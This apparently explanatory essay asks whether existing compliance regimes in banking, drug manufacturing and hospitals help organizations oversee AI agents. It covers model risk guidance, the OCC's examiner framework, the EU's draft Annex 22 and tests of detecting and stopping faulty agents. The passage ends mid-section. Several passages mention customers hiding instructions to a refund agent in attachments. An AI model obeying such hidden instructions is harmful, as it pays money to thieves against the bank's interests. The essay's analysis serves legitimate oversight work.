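# Does existing compliance infrastructure help or hinder organizations in overseeing AI agents?

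## What compliance infrastructure is and what overseeing an AI agent requires

Compliance infrastructure is the staff, procedures, records and reviews that an organization keeps to meet its regulatory duties and prove that it does. Banks, drug makers and hospitals have had it for decades, mostly to supervise people, machines and statistical formulas. They are now also using AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools and acting on other systems. These agents are built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce more text. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether existing compliance infrastructure helps organizations oversee AI agents.

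Three hypothetical but ordinary deployments raise the question of whether existing compliance staff make an organization better able to oversee an AI agent. A bank's agent handles disputed card payments by reading customers' messages, looking up the transactions and issuing refunds. A drug maker's agent pulls the sensor logs for a batch that ran too warm and drafts the report on the cause. A hospital's agent reads discharge notes and books follow-up appointments. Each organization already has people who check such work, or at least similar work. The bank has a model risk group, the drug maker has a quality unit, and the hospital has a compliance office and various committees.

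One answer is that regulated organizations start with an advantage because they already have the lists, reviewers and records that any overseer would need. Another is that rules written for statistical models do not fit agents, so applying them takes effort and misses the dangerous part. The most pessimistic answer is that compliance work can replace control, so an organization completes its paperwork and satisfies inspectors without getting better at catching bad actions. All three can be true of different parts of the same bank, so judging them requires knowing what compliance departments do.

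### Banks and model risk management

Banking comes closest to having a discipline for checking software that makes judgments. Banks practice model risk management (MRM), which means listing, testing, approving and monitoring quantitative models. For fifteen years the reference text for MRM in the United States was SR 11-7, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the Federal Reserve wrote with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. On 17 April 2026 those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope.

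In this vocabulary, a model is a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to input data to produce a numerical estimate. The standard example is a credit scorecard, which takes an applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns a probability of default. Supervisors have written about scorecards since at least 1997, when the OCC issued examination guidance on them. The OCC withdrew that guidance too, in *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026).

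How much scrutiny a model gets depends on its materiality. Under SR 26-2, materiality combines exposure (how much business depends on the model's output, measured for instance by the size of the loan portfolio) with purpose (a model that serves a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier). A bank may do little more with an immaterial model than identify it and monitor whether it becomes material.

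Banks use an inventory to identify their models. Under the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a bank should make a specific party responsible for one firm-wide list of all models in use, in development or recently retired. Each entry should give the model's purpose, its inputs, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible, the date of its last update and the dates of past and planned validations.

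Validation is the assessment of whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. It has three parts. To judge *conceptual soundness*, validators examine whether the design makes sense, including why the developers chose these variables, whether their data resemble the bank's own applicants, and how far the score moves when one input changes slightly. *Outcomes analysis* compares predictions with what happened. Suppose the scorecard gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, so that about 30 should default. If defaults are independent of one another, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or roughly 5.4, so any count from 19 to 41 is unremarkable, but validators would investigate a count of 60. Real defaults cluster in recessions, which widens the range. *Ongoing monitoring* after launch tracks whether the mix of applicants has changed, whether another department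 has begun using the score for a product its developers never had in mind, and how often loan officers override it. The Federal Reserve and OCC treated frequent overrides as a common sign that a model needs rework.

The principle behind all of this is what the agencies call effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Outsiders tend to forget about standing, but without it a validator can be right and still lose the argument to a profitable business line. The 2011 text also warns about relying on a model's users for criticism, because they seldom dispute an error that works in their favour.

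Banks divide responsibility for risk among three "lines of defence". *Corporate governance* (Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, 2026) describes the scheme for banks worldwide. The first line is the business line, which owns the risks it runs. The second consists of the risk management function, which is independent of the business and measures and reports those risks, and the compliance function. The third is internal audit, which checks on the board's behalf that the arrangement works. The OCC's guidelines for large US banks (2025) assign the same roles to front line units, independent risk management and internal audit. For the refund agent, the payments department would answer for what the agent does, the model risk group would be responsible for questioning it, and the auditors would check whether that questioning took place.

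SR 26-2 kept most of these ideas and relaxed the demands around them. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), compared the two texts point by point, and the main changes are these:

| | SR 11-7 (2011 to 2026) | SR 26-2 (since April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that turns data into estimates by means of theory and assumptions | Only complex methods; simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rule-based software fall outside |
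| Which banks | No size threshold from the Federal Reserve or OCC | Chiefly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Models from vendors | Evidence and test results from the vendor, monitoring against the bank's own outcomes, a contingency plan | An understanding of the model, monitoring and outcomes analysis; no explicit contingency plan |
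| Force | Formally non-binding, with repeated mention of supervisory expectations | Openly non-binding; departing from it brings no criticism by itself |

As a qualification to the last row, supervisors can still act against a bank if its poor handling of models is an unsafe practice or breaks a law. But a bank can now drop a validation step more easily than it could in 2015.

### Drug makers and the quality unit

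Drug makers must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP, or "current" GMP, CGMP, in the United States), which governs buildings, equipment, staff, procedures and records. *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains the reasoning. Testing destroys tablets, so a manufacturer might test only 100 from a batch of 2 million, and a patient cannot tell a bad tablet by looking at it. The FDA therefore wants manufacturers to control the process that makes the tablets as well as test the tablets themselves.

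*Responsibilities of quality control unit*, a rule in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires every drug manufacturer to have a quality unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels, finished drugs, and any procedure or specification that affects the product. *Production record review*, a neighbouring rule in the eCFR, requires the unit to review and approve all of a batch's production records before the batch is released, and requires a thorough investigation of any unexplained discrepancy. Unlike a bank's model validators, who have to persuade others, the quality unit can itself refuse to release a batch.

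"Validation" here instead means documented proof that a process or system does what it should. The FDA regards it as a legal requirement for manufacturing processes and expects companies to supply the proof through designed experiments and data collected from development into commercial production. The eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* also requires companies to check automated equipment routinely under a written program. They must check the accuracy of computer inputs and outputs too, at a frequency based on the system's complexity and reliability. For some steps that normally require one person to act and another to check, equipment may do the work if a person checks that it did so properly. These rules were written with scales and control systems in mind, but the same approach applies fairly easily to the deviation agent.

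*Controls for closed systems* in the eCFR applies to companies that keep electronic records in systems whose access they control. They must validate the system, limit it to authorized people, and keep an audit trail, a time-stamped record of who or what took each action. Later changes may not obscure earlier entries. Companies must also hold individuals responsible for actions taken under their electronic signatures. This duty is awkward to apply when an agent prepares a document and an inattentive employee signs it.

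### Hospitals

Hospitals have no single equivalent of the model risk group or the quality unit. Their compliance duties come from several sources, and most have little to do with how well software performs.

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, restricts who may see and share patient records. Its security rule also requires hospitals to record and examine activity in the systems that hold them. The resulting logs can show who opened a chart, but not whether the advice that followed was sound. Device regulation covers performance, but the FDA deals mainly with the manufacturer, which has to make the case for its product. In 2016 Congress removed most administrative software and some decision-support tools from the legal definition of a device, so the FDA would probably never review an agent that books appointments.

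Hospital clinical quality committees review deaths, infections, medication errors and the work of individual doctors. They are good at tracing a harm to its causes, but they usually start after a patient has been harmed or nearly harmed. Accreditation adds outside review. The Joint Commission (2025), a nonprofit founded in 1951, evaluates more than 23,000 US healthcare organizations and programs against its standards. Apart from device review, nobody designed these arrangements to test software output.

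That has begun to change slightly. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies, have written guidance under which hospitals would need governance structures, monitoring dashboards, incident reporting and documentation for AI. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) notes that these measures parallel the accreditation, event reporting and risk management that hospitals already know, but that compliance will plausibly still take substantial new investment. The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification, and in July 2026 Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced that it was the first health system to earn it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the program does not validate or certify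 individual AI products. A hospital could therefore meet the certification's requirements and still use an agent that misreads one in ten discharge notes.

### How an agent differs from a scorecard

An agent works in a loop. The language model receives an instruction and some context, and produces either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a database search, a payment or an email. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and returns the result. The model then selects the next step, and the loop repeats until the model marks the task finished or reaches a limit. In the refund case, one complaint might take a dozen rounds.

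A scorecard accepts a fixed set of fields, whereas the refund agent accepts whatever a customer types or attaches. Nobody can list the agent's possible inputs beforehand, and some may come from people trying to manipulate it. The scorecard also gives the same applicant the same score every time. A language model usually picks each next word partly at random from a range of likely ones, so the agent can grant a refund for one complaint and refuse it for an identical one.

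The agent's tools matter more than either of these, at least for safety. A scorecard produces a number, and a loan officer or another system then decides what to do about it, whereas the agent moves the money itself. That separate decision gave someone a chance to object before a mistaken estimate became a loss to the bank, and a deployment may or may not preserve it.

Last, the bank seldom owns the language model. It rents one from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which can revise or retire the version the agent calls. Banks already bought models from vendors in 2011, and the Federal Reserve and OCC expected those vendors to update their products and share monitoring results with clients. But a revision to a general-purpose language model can change its behaviour on tasks the developer did not have in mind, such as refunds, even when the bank's own code stays the same.

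Supervisors have started to classify AI by its potential effects. In November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its bank examiners that covers uses of AI such as payments and customer service. The framework uses "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order, to mean AI in general. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may classify its uses by their potential consequences, how much agency it gives the AI and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. Under that approach, a simple agent that can pay refunds could well rank as higher risk than a sophisticated one that only drafts memos.

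### Know, notice, stop, repair

Overseeing an AI agent means being able to know which agents are running, notice a harmful action, stop it in time, and repair the damage. Any one of these abilities can fail even when the other three work.

*Knowing* which agents are in use takes more than a list of approved projects. An employee can deploy an agent by switching on a feature in office software the company already pays for, and that agent may never appear in an inventory. The overseer also has to know what each agent can access and do, because a description like "customer service assistant" leaves out that the agent can issue payments.

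*Noticing* depends largely on speed. Suppose the refund agent develops a fault and wrongly pays out 40 refunds an hour, day and night. If the only check is a weekly report, as many as 6,720 bad payments may go out before anyone sees the pattern. An alarm that reaches a person within the hour cuts that to about 40. The yearly review that SR 11-7 set as the minimum for a model was never meant to catch this kind of fault.

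To *stop* an agent, someone needs both the authority and the means. The Federal Reserve and OCC addressed authority by saying that risk-control staff should be able to restrict the use of a model. If the model is a scorecard, people can simply stop consulting it. But an agent in the middle of a task may hold active credentials on several systems and have half a dozen actions under way, and the person with the authority to stop it may not know which of these to cut off.

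*Repair* depends on what the agent did. The bank can reverse a refund and the hospital can rebook an appointment, if the records show which refunds or appointments were wrong. Drug makers have practice with a harder kind of repair, the recall, in which they trace a faulty batch and take it off the market. Some actions can't be repaired, such as sending an email that contains a patient's diagnosis.

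For any of the four, evidence that a control exists does not show that it works. The 2011 text treats a pattern of actual cases in which validation led a bank to change a model, or the way it used one, as a sign that the validators have influence, and treats their place on the organization chart as weaker evidence. It also tells internal auditors to assess whether the model inventory is accurate and complete. Conversely, failing to comply does not prove that a product is defective. The FDA explains that US law classes a drug as "adulterated" if its maker did not follow CGMP, the required manufacturing practices, even where there is nothing wrong with the drug itself.

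An organization can use ordinary tests to find out which kind of control it has over its agents. It can search its network for agents and compare the results with its inventory. It can insert a harmful action into a test copy of the system and time how long it takes someone to raise the alarm. It can have the duty officer shut an agent down on a normal working day and see what keeps running. It can also try to reverse fifty of last month's refunds in a rehearsal. A policy document that requires these tests is still only evidence that the organization has the control.

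## The view that regulated organizations start ahead

Supporters of this view think that banks, drug makers and hospitals already know how to do most of what overseeing an agent requires, even if their rules were not written with agents in mind. They argue that a bank that keeps a list of its risky systems and employs people who can reject them can add agents to work it does every week. A company with no such history would have to set up that work and persuade its staff to put up with it.

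Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that recent federal guidance had stopped short of setting rules for banks' use of AI, but that examiners already had some tools for making sure these systems operate safely. Patrick Harker is a professor at the Wharton School and was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, according to his American Banker profile, *Patrick T. Harker*. The regional Federal Reserve banks examine banks in their districts, so he knows the tools at first hand, though he may also think better of them than an outsider would.

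Bankers and their advisers have made similar arguments. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepted that AI was moving too fast for regulators to write definitive guidance but argued that banks must confront the risks anyway. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* considers whether model risk management and the review of outside suppliers are still the right frameworks for agents, and concludes that many of their principles still apply. The association lobbies for banks, which have reasons to prefer familiar frameworks to new rules, but its conclusion could still be right.

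Sultan Meghji, who writes a newsletter on banking, advises banks to sort their AI systems by risk and put the riskiest through the program they already have for validating, monitoring and documenting models. Where that program fits poorly, for example because a vendor keeps updating the language model, he says the bank should document the gap and the control that compensates for it. He thinks banks go wrong when they treat AI as a new category that needs its own committee, its own policy and "eighteen months of consultants".

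### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners issued on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54, comes closest to an official version of the view. In a footnote, the OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic AI, so it covers what SR 26-2 left out, though only as advice to examiners.

The OCC's main instruction to examiners is not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Banks also don't need to define a separate "risk appetite" for it, meaning how much of that risk the board will accept. The OCC's reasoning is that AI creates or changes risks that banks already manage. The refund agent causes an operational loss if it pays the wrong customer and a compliance problem if it refuses refunds that the law requires. An agent that approves bad loans adds to credit risk. Banks already have an owner, limits and a reporting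 line for each of these risks, so they can oversee agents without first creating an AI department.

Recording AI risk under separate categories can hide a shared cause. Suppose a developer revises its language model and three of a bank's agents, in refunds, fraud and lending, all get slightly worse. Each department may record a modest problem under its own heading, and nobody may notice that the three are connected. The OCC suggests that the framework can help examiners trace how AI risk spreads between categories, but it is careful not to require banks to add up that risk.

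The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six pillars:

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the agent may carry out | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What prevents unauthorized, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Human controls (people who approve or watch what the agent does); cybersecurity; privacy; legal compliance; handling of data; model risk management |
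| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect, contain, recover from and remedy a failure while critical business continues | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls keep working | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

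Human controls and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars. Most components correspond to a department or routine that large banks have had for years, which is much of the argument that they have a head start. The resilience pillar also comes close to covering three of the four abilities oversight requires: to notice, stop and repair.

The OCC's new framework departs furthest from older practice in how it ranks systems. SR 26-2 ranks them by materiality, while the new framework suggests ranking each use of AI by its consequences, by human oversight and by the "transfer of agency", meaning how much the bank lets the system decide and do. The OCC says, for example, that a simple, rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated drafting aid.

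SR 26-2's definition of a model excludes fixed rule-based software, so a bank that kept strictly to the definition could leave the paying agent out of its model inventory. Ranking by consequence brings the agent back into view. An agent's ranking can also change while its code stays the same. If the payments department raises the refund agent's limit from $50 to $5,000, a mistake can cost a hundred times as much. Morrison Foerster lists reversibility and the scope of an agent's permissions among the factors a bank may weigh, and notes that a bank may repeat the assessment after any material change.

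The framework guides examiners and sets no expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess their own AI, and that nothing in it is enforceable. The text uses "may" and "could" throughout. But Schroeder (2026) observed in the Reuters report *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. A bank that knows what the examiner is likely to ask will usually prepare an answer, even if it doesn't have to.

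### State examiners

State regulators had acted first, when the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, their national association, released its own framework for examining AI on 16 September 2026. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, described the framework as a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and wrote that states supervise about 79% of US banks. That figure is based on the number of banks, and many of the largest have national charters and are supervised by the OCC instead. The framework also covers state-licensed nonbank financial companies, according to the association's announcement as reproduced by Targeted News Service.

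By November, PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) was describing AI oversight as part of routine state supervision, with more concrete expectations about how institutions document their use of AI, manage its risks and protect consumers. This extends the argument for a head start to smaller banks. A small state bank may have no full-time model validator, and SR 26-2 is mainly for much larger banks. But an examiner does visit the small bank and ask for documents, so it has at least one part of the compliance infrastructure.

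### What carries over

A regulated organization's most basic advantage is its habit of keeping an inventory. A bank that has listed its models for fifteen years has already settled the routine questions that cause new inventories to fail, such as who must register a system, who updates the entry and what happens to a manager who doesn't comply. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework suggests what to record for an agent: what it is and isn't designed to do, who or what may invoke it (since one agent can call another), which data and systems it may reach, which actions it could take, and when a person should review or suspend it. Entries like this would help the bank understand its agents better than a list of product names would.

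Giving people the authority to say no is harder than compiling a list. A drug maker's quality unit can by law refuse a procedure or a batch, and everyone in the factory knows it. A software company's first AI reviewer has to earn that standing in the first quarter of working with a product team. Existing authority helps only if someone explicitly extends it to agents. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* suggests testing whether a bank could tell its regulator, without first making a phone call, which individual is accountable for each agent in its critical processes. The bank has to name a person, "not the committee, not the function".

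That authority usually takes effect at approval gates, the points in a project's life that it cannot pass without someone's consent. The refund agent might at first only propose refunds, then pay small ones, then pay larger ones, with a gate before each step. Drug makers and banks already run projects this way, so a reviewer can withhold a dangerous permission before the agent ever has it. (Approving an agent's individual actions as it works is a different task with its own weaknesses.)

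Hospitals are probably strongest in incident reporting, since their quality committees already depend on it. A nurse who finds that the agent has booked a follow-up for the wrong patient has a form to fill in and an office that will read it. A company without such a system may learn about the same mistake from an angry customer, or not at all. The OCC framework also provides for internal reports on incidents, exceptions to controls and compensation of customers. Reporting helps organizations notice and repair mistakes but does little to stop them, because a report normally follows the harm.

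Experience with vendor review carries over to AI agents because organizations get most of their language models from outside suppliers. Banks have long had to ask what they would do if a supplier failed. The Consumer Bankers Association asks similar questions about AI, such as what happens when a critical provider changes its model, suffers an outage or a cyberattack, or becomes difficult to replace. A procurement team that has asked these questions about payment processors knows to write notice periods into a contract and to keep a fallback ready. However, it may have less bargaining power with a leading AI developer than with an ordinary supplier.

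The last asset regulated organizations have is an outside regulator who can ask for proof. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI. One question was whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems. Most companies outside regulated industries will never have to answer that question to anyone with power over them. It is less clear how hard examiners will press. In a speech on AI in banking, a Federal Reserve official said supervision was shifting towards the matters that lead to a bank's failure. A refund agent that makes a few thousand wrong payments hurts customers without threatening the bank, so it might get little attention.

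### Why earlier knowledge should help

The theory behind the head start comes from research on how companies innovate. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined the term as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, because people learn by connecting new ideas to old ones. They cited a study in which students who had learned the programming language Pascal, and so already understood what a program was, picked up a second language, Lisp, more effectively than students who were learning to program for the first time.

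Cohen and Levinthal argue that a company's capacity to absorb new knowledge depends on both what its employees know and how well that knowledge travels between departments. They also conclude that research spending produces inventions and keeps a firm able to understand other people's inventions, so a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to see that a new development matters.

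The same reasoning applies fairly naturally to oversight, where experienced staff can ask good first questions without being experts on language models. A bank's fraud investigators know that customers sometimes submit false documents, so they should quickly grasp that a customer might hide instructions to the refund agent in an attachment. A validator who has spent years asking whether test data resemble real applicants will ask whether a vendor's test complaints resemble real ones.

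However, the theory is about how easily an organization learns. It predicts that a bank will improve faster once it starts working on overseeing agents, but not that the bank will have good control on the day it switches an agent on. Cohen and Levinthal were also writing about research and commercial innovation. Compliance departments may learn differently, since their staff often get more blame for departing from a procedure than credit for improving it.

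### A good habit applied to the wrong object

The main objection to this view is that an organization can apply good oversight habits to the wrong thing. Suppose a bank rents one language model and five departments build agents on it. The bank's inventory is a list of models, so the model gets one entry, and validators approve it for "customer communication and internal productivity". One of the five agents answers questions about opening hours, and another issues refunds. The inventory correctly lists every model, but it doesn't show that anything in the bank can move money without human involvement. Years of practice may even make the problem worse, because managers trust a list that has worked well in the past.

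Cohen and Levinthal's theory allows for this. They said that *related* knowledge helps, and someone has to judge which knowledge is related. They also warned that people who share a specialized language communicate well with each other but may have trouble using outside knowledge. A model risk group whose members all speak fluently about default rates could fit that description.

Supporters can reasonably reply that the newer guidance calls for assessing how a model is used, not just the model itself. The OCC asks examiners to consider the use case, its permissions and its consequences, so the five agents would need five assessments even though they share a model. The American Banker article likewise says that departments from procurement to internal audit must update their assumptions for machines that act "without being asked". Meghji also says to write down each place where the old program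 strains, which implies that there will be several.

The disagreement is about how much of the old program an organization can keep after correcting it. A bank starts ahead if it can keep its registration rules, its reviewers' standing and its gates, and has to change only what it lists and tests. If it has to retrain the reviewers, rebuild the tests and replace the monitoring, it may spend as much as a newcomer and also have to persuade people that their old method no longer works. Supervisors have not settled the matter. In the speech, the Federal Reserve official raised, as an open question, which aspects of model risk management should apply to AI.

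### What would count against the view

Raw incident counts would be weak evidence of whether regulated organizations oversee agents better. Suppose a bank with 20 agents reports four harmful actions in a year and a software company with 200 agents also reports four. The bank's rate per agent is ten times as high, but the bank is required to report incidents and has a system for doing so, so it may be noticing more of them. A bank that deploys agents slowly will also have fewer incidents than one that rushes, however good its oversight is. Industry surveys have the added problem of relying mostly on what companies say about themselves.

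Testing with planted faults avoids some of this, because the tester knows how many faults there are. If testers inserted 50 harmful actions into test copies of comparable agents at banks and at unregulated companies, they could measure how many each group caught and how long it took to stop them. If the view is right, the banks should do better. Finding no difference would be strong evidence against the view. So would network searches that found unlisted agents as often at banks as at companies of similar size with no inventory rule.

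SR 26-2 may accidentally create a useful comparison between banks just below and just above $30 billion in assets, because the smaller banks now have less reason to maintain a full model risk program. If they let their programs shrink over the next few years and still catch and stop faulty agents as well as the larger banks, the programs were probably not what made oversight effective. The threshold dates only from April 2026, so any difference will take time to appear.

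A bank could also check its own history for times when reviewers blocked an agent's launch, removed a permission or sent a design back. Reviewers who have the power to refuse should sometimes have used it. If a bank has reviewed a hundred agents and every one kept the same permissions its developers first asked for, the reviews have probably added only delay.

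## The view that rules written for models do not fit agents

Some consultants, bankers and regulators argue that existing rules rely on features that agents lack. Model validators expect a fixed set of inputs and a numerical output, and a drug maker's validation staff expect the system in use to be the same one they tested. Regulators made the argument most clearly in 2025 and 2026, when they left language models out of the guidance that US banks use for their models and out of a draft rule for European drug factories.

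### The footnote in SR 26-2

In a four-sentence footnote to SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because the models are "novel and rapidly evolving." They leave each bank to choose suitable controls, guided by its own risk management and governance practices. They also confirm that the guidance still applies to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

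The guidance therefore covers a fraud detector based on ordinary machine learning but not the refund agent. The agencies define neither of the excluded terms, and some systems combine covered and excluded parts. Suppose a lending agent reads an application, calls the bank's credit scorecard and then writes to the applicant with a decision. Validators still have to test the scorecard, but the guidance doesn't cover the agent's work before and after it. If the agent misreads an income of $48,000 as $84,000, the scorecard will work correctly but score the applicant on the wrong income. Stanley describes a similar chain that auditors are already following, in which a generative tool's output enters a bank's credit models and then affects the bank's reserves for expected loan losses.

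The refund agent might have fallen outside the rules even without the footnote. Under the agencies' definition, a model produces "quantitative estimates", and a refund isn't an estimate. But one could argue that the language model inside the agent is a statistical method for estimating which word comes next. Both readings are defensible, so two banks could buy the same agent and disagree about whether it is a model.

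The agencies presented the exclusion as temporary. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that announced the new guidance, they said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request formally asks for public comment and often comes before new guidance. It was still only a plan in June, when regulators were already asking banks in writing and in conversation how they used AI, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. On 9 July, nearly three months after the announcement, the consulting firm CRA still described the request as planned in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The OCC's November framework for examiners has since filled part of the gap for the banks the OCC supervises.

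### Europe's draft rule for drug factories

European regulators took a harder line in July 2025, when they published Annex 22, a six-page draft addition on AI to the EU's GMP rules. The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, now closed, invited comments on the draft and on revised rules for documentation and computer systems.

According to Drapeau's *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (2026), the draft covers machine-learning models only if they are static, meaning their parameters don't change during use, and deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. It excludes generative AI and language models by name and states that they "should not be used in critical GMP applications", which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other work, a company may use a language model if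 qualified staff take responsibility for checking that its output suits the purpose.

US and European regulators both decided that their rules for models did not fit language models, but they responded very differently. A US bank may deploy the refund agent and choose the controls itself, while a European drug maker could not use language models for critical decisions if the draft became final as written.

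The European line between critical and noncritical uses could be hard to apply to the drug maker's agent that investigates a batch that ran too warm. Fetching the sensor logs for a human investigator is probably not critical, but determining the cause probably is, because the decision to release the batch may depend on it. Drapeau makes a similar distinction between summarizing past deviations (departures from the approved process) and working out their root cause. Both jobs may use the same model and records, but the company needs very different evidence that the system can do each one.

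He also points out that the word "agent" appears nowhere in the draft. A company has to classify its agent by the properties the draft defines, so an agent built on a language model counts as generative and falls outside its scope. Vendors already sell agents to drug makers, but the draft addresses them mostly by implication.

For the models it does cover, Europe's draft Annex 22 lets a company do less testing if a person makes the final decision. According to compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the company must then monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. The person may have to review every output, depending on how critical the process is. Bhandari considers this oversight harder than testing, because most teams have far more practice at testing software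 than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

The draft drew about 1,300 comments. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors' working group led the drafting, reported in *Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development* that the consultation suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI in medicines manufacturing. The agency then held a workshop, where experts presented their views in an open session on 30 June 2026 and the drafting group reviewed them in a closed session on 1 July.

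The EMA's questions to the experts show how much was unsettled. Drug inspectors have dealt with validated computer systems for decades, but the agency still had to ask outsiders what validation should consist of for adaptive models. It also asked how guardrails (software checks that block or flag bad output) could remain effective after the underlying model changed, and whether some critical decisions should stay off limits whatever the safeguards.

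The EMA expects the workshop to produce a report. In February the agency said it expected a final annex by the end of 2026, but on 4 November the text was still a consultation draft, according to Pharmaceutical Online. Drapeau thinks the workshop makes a softer rule likely, though he acknowledges this is his own reading of how institutions behave.

### How a definition decides what people check

The case against the old rules begins with the fact that compliance staff usually work from a list, and a definition determines what goes on it. Suppose an analyst decides that the refund agent doesn't meet the definition of a model. The agent gets no entry in the model inventory, so it has no validation date and no owner whom the model risk group can call. A year later, internal auditors test the program by choosing 40 of the inventory's 400 entries at random. Even if they checked all 400, they would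 miss the agent, and their clean report would still be accurate about every model on the list.

A bank can prevent this by listing its agents as models anyway, but then it may test them for the wrong things. The refund agent makes no predictions for outcomes analysis to check, so validators might instead measure how often it agrees with the decisions that staff made in 1,000 past disputes. If it agrees in 970 of them, the 97% rate is useful, but it counts wrongly refusing a $20 refund the same as wrongly paying $5,000 to a thief. The past disputes may also include no customers who hid instructions to an AI in an attachment, since nobody had a reason to try that on human staff. Managers who see "validated" beside the agent's name may assume that someone tested how costly its errors are and whether it follows hidden instructions.

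Drapeau finds the same mismatch in Annex 22, where four of the controls are hard to apply to a language model that a company rents from a vendor. These include proving that the model has never seen the test data and controlling which version is running.

Stanley worries about the opposite error, in which an ill-fitting test keeps out a useful tool. His example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities at machine speed. Attackers are probably already using similar tools without having to validate them first. In his view, a bank therefore takes more risk if it can't deploy a defensive tool because its process suits loan-loss models.

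He considers it "nearly impossible" to validate such tools fully before deployment, partly because vendors keep updating them. That seems too strong as a general claim. Developers often sell access to fixed, dated versions of a language model, and a bank that uses one can at least test the version it will run for the next few months. The bank still can't anticipate everything customers will send, so the test will support a narrower claim than a scorecard's validation does.

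### When a strength gets in the way

Research on product development suggests why a good compliance department might keep using the wrong test. In *Core Capabilities and Core Rigidities* (1992), Dorothy Leonard-Barton examined twenty projects to develop new products and processes at five companies. Each company's core capabilities, the things it did distinctively well, helped some projects and hindered others that needed something different. She called the hindering side of a capability a core rigidity.

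Leonard-Barton divided a capability into four parts: employees' skills, technical systems, managerial systems, and the values that determine which kinds of knowledge the company respects. In a model risk group, all four work well for scorecards. The skills are largely statistical. The technical systems include the inventory database and the validation template, which might have a required field for the variable the model predicts. Managers may reward validators for clearing the backlog, and everyone may believe that a system with a complete validation file is safe.

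She found technical systems easier to change than values. A bank could add a field for an agent's permissions to its template within weeks, but validators who have spent their careers judging estimates may take much longer to accept that permissions matter more than accuracy.

Project managers in her study responded to rigidities in four ways: they abandoned the project, went back to what the company already did well, moved the work to a part of the company that suited it better, or isolated it from the rest of the company. A bank that pushes its refund agent through the scorecard template is going back to what it already does well. A bank that creates a separate AI team is isolating the work. Sultan Meghji warned banks against something similar when he criticized giving AI its own committee and policy.

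This is compatible with Cohen and Levinthal's theory that prior knowledge helps a firm learn. An experienced validator may understand an agent sooner than a newcomer would and still use the familiar template under a deadline. But Leonard-Barton studied engineers developing products, and twenty cases can't establish how often compliance departments become rigid. Since the same capability can help or hinder, a bank has to look at what its validators do with agents to find out which effect it has.

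### Countries that kept AI inside

Leaving agents out was a choice, and other regulators have chosen differently. CRA describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent.

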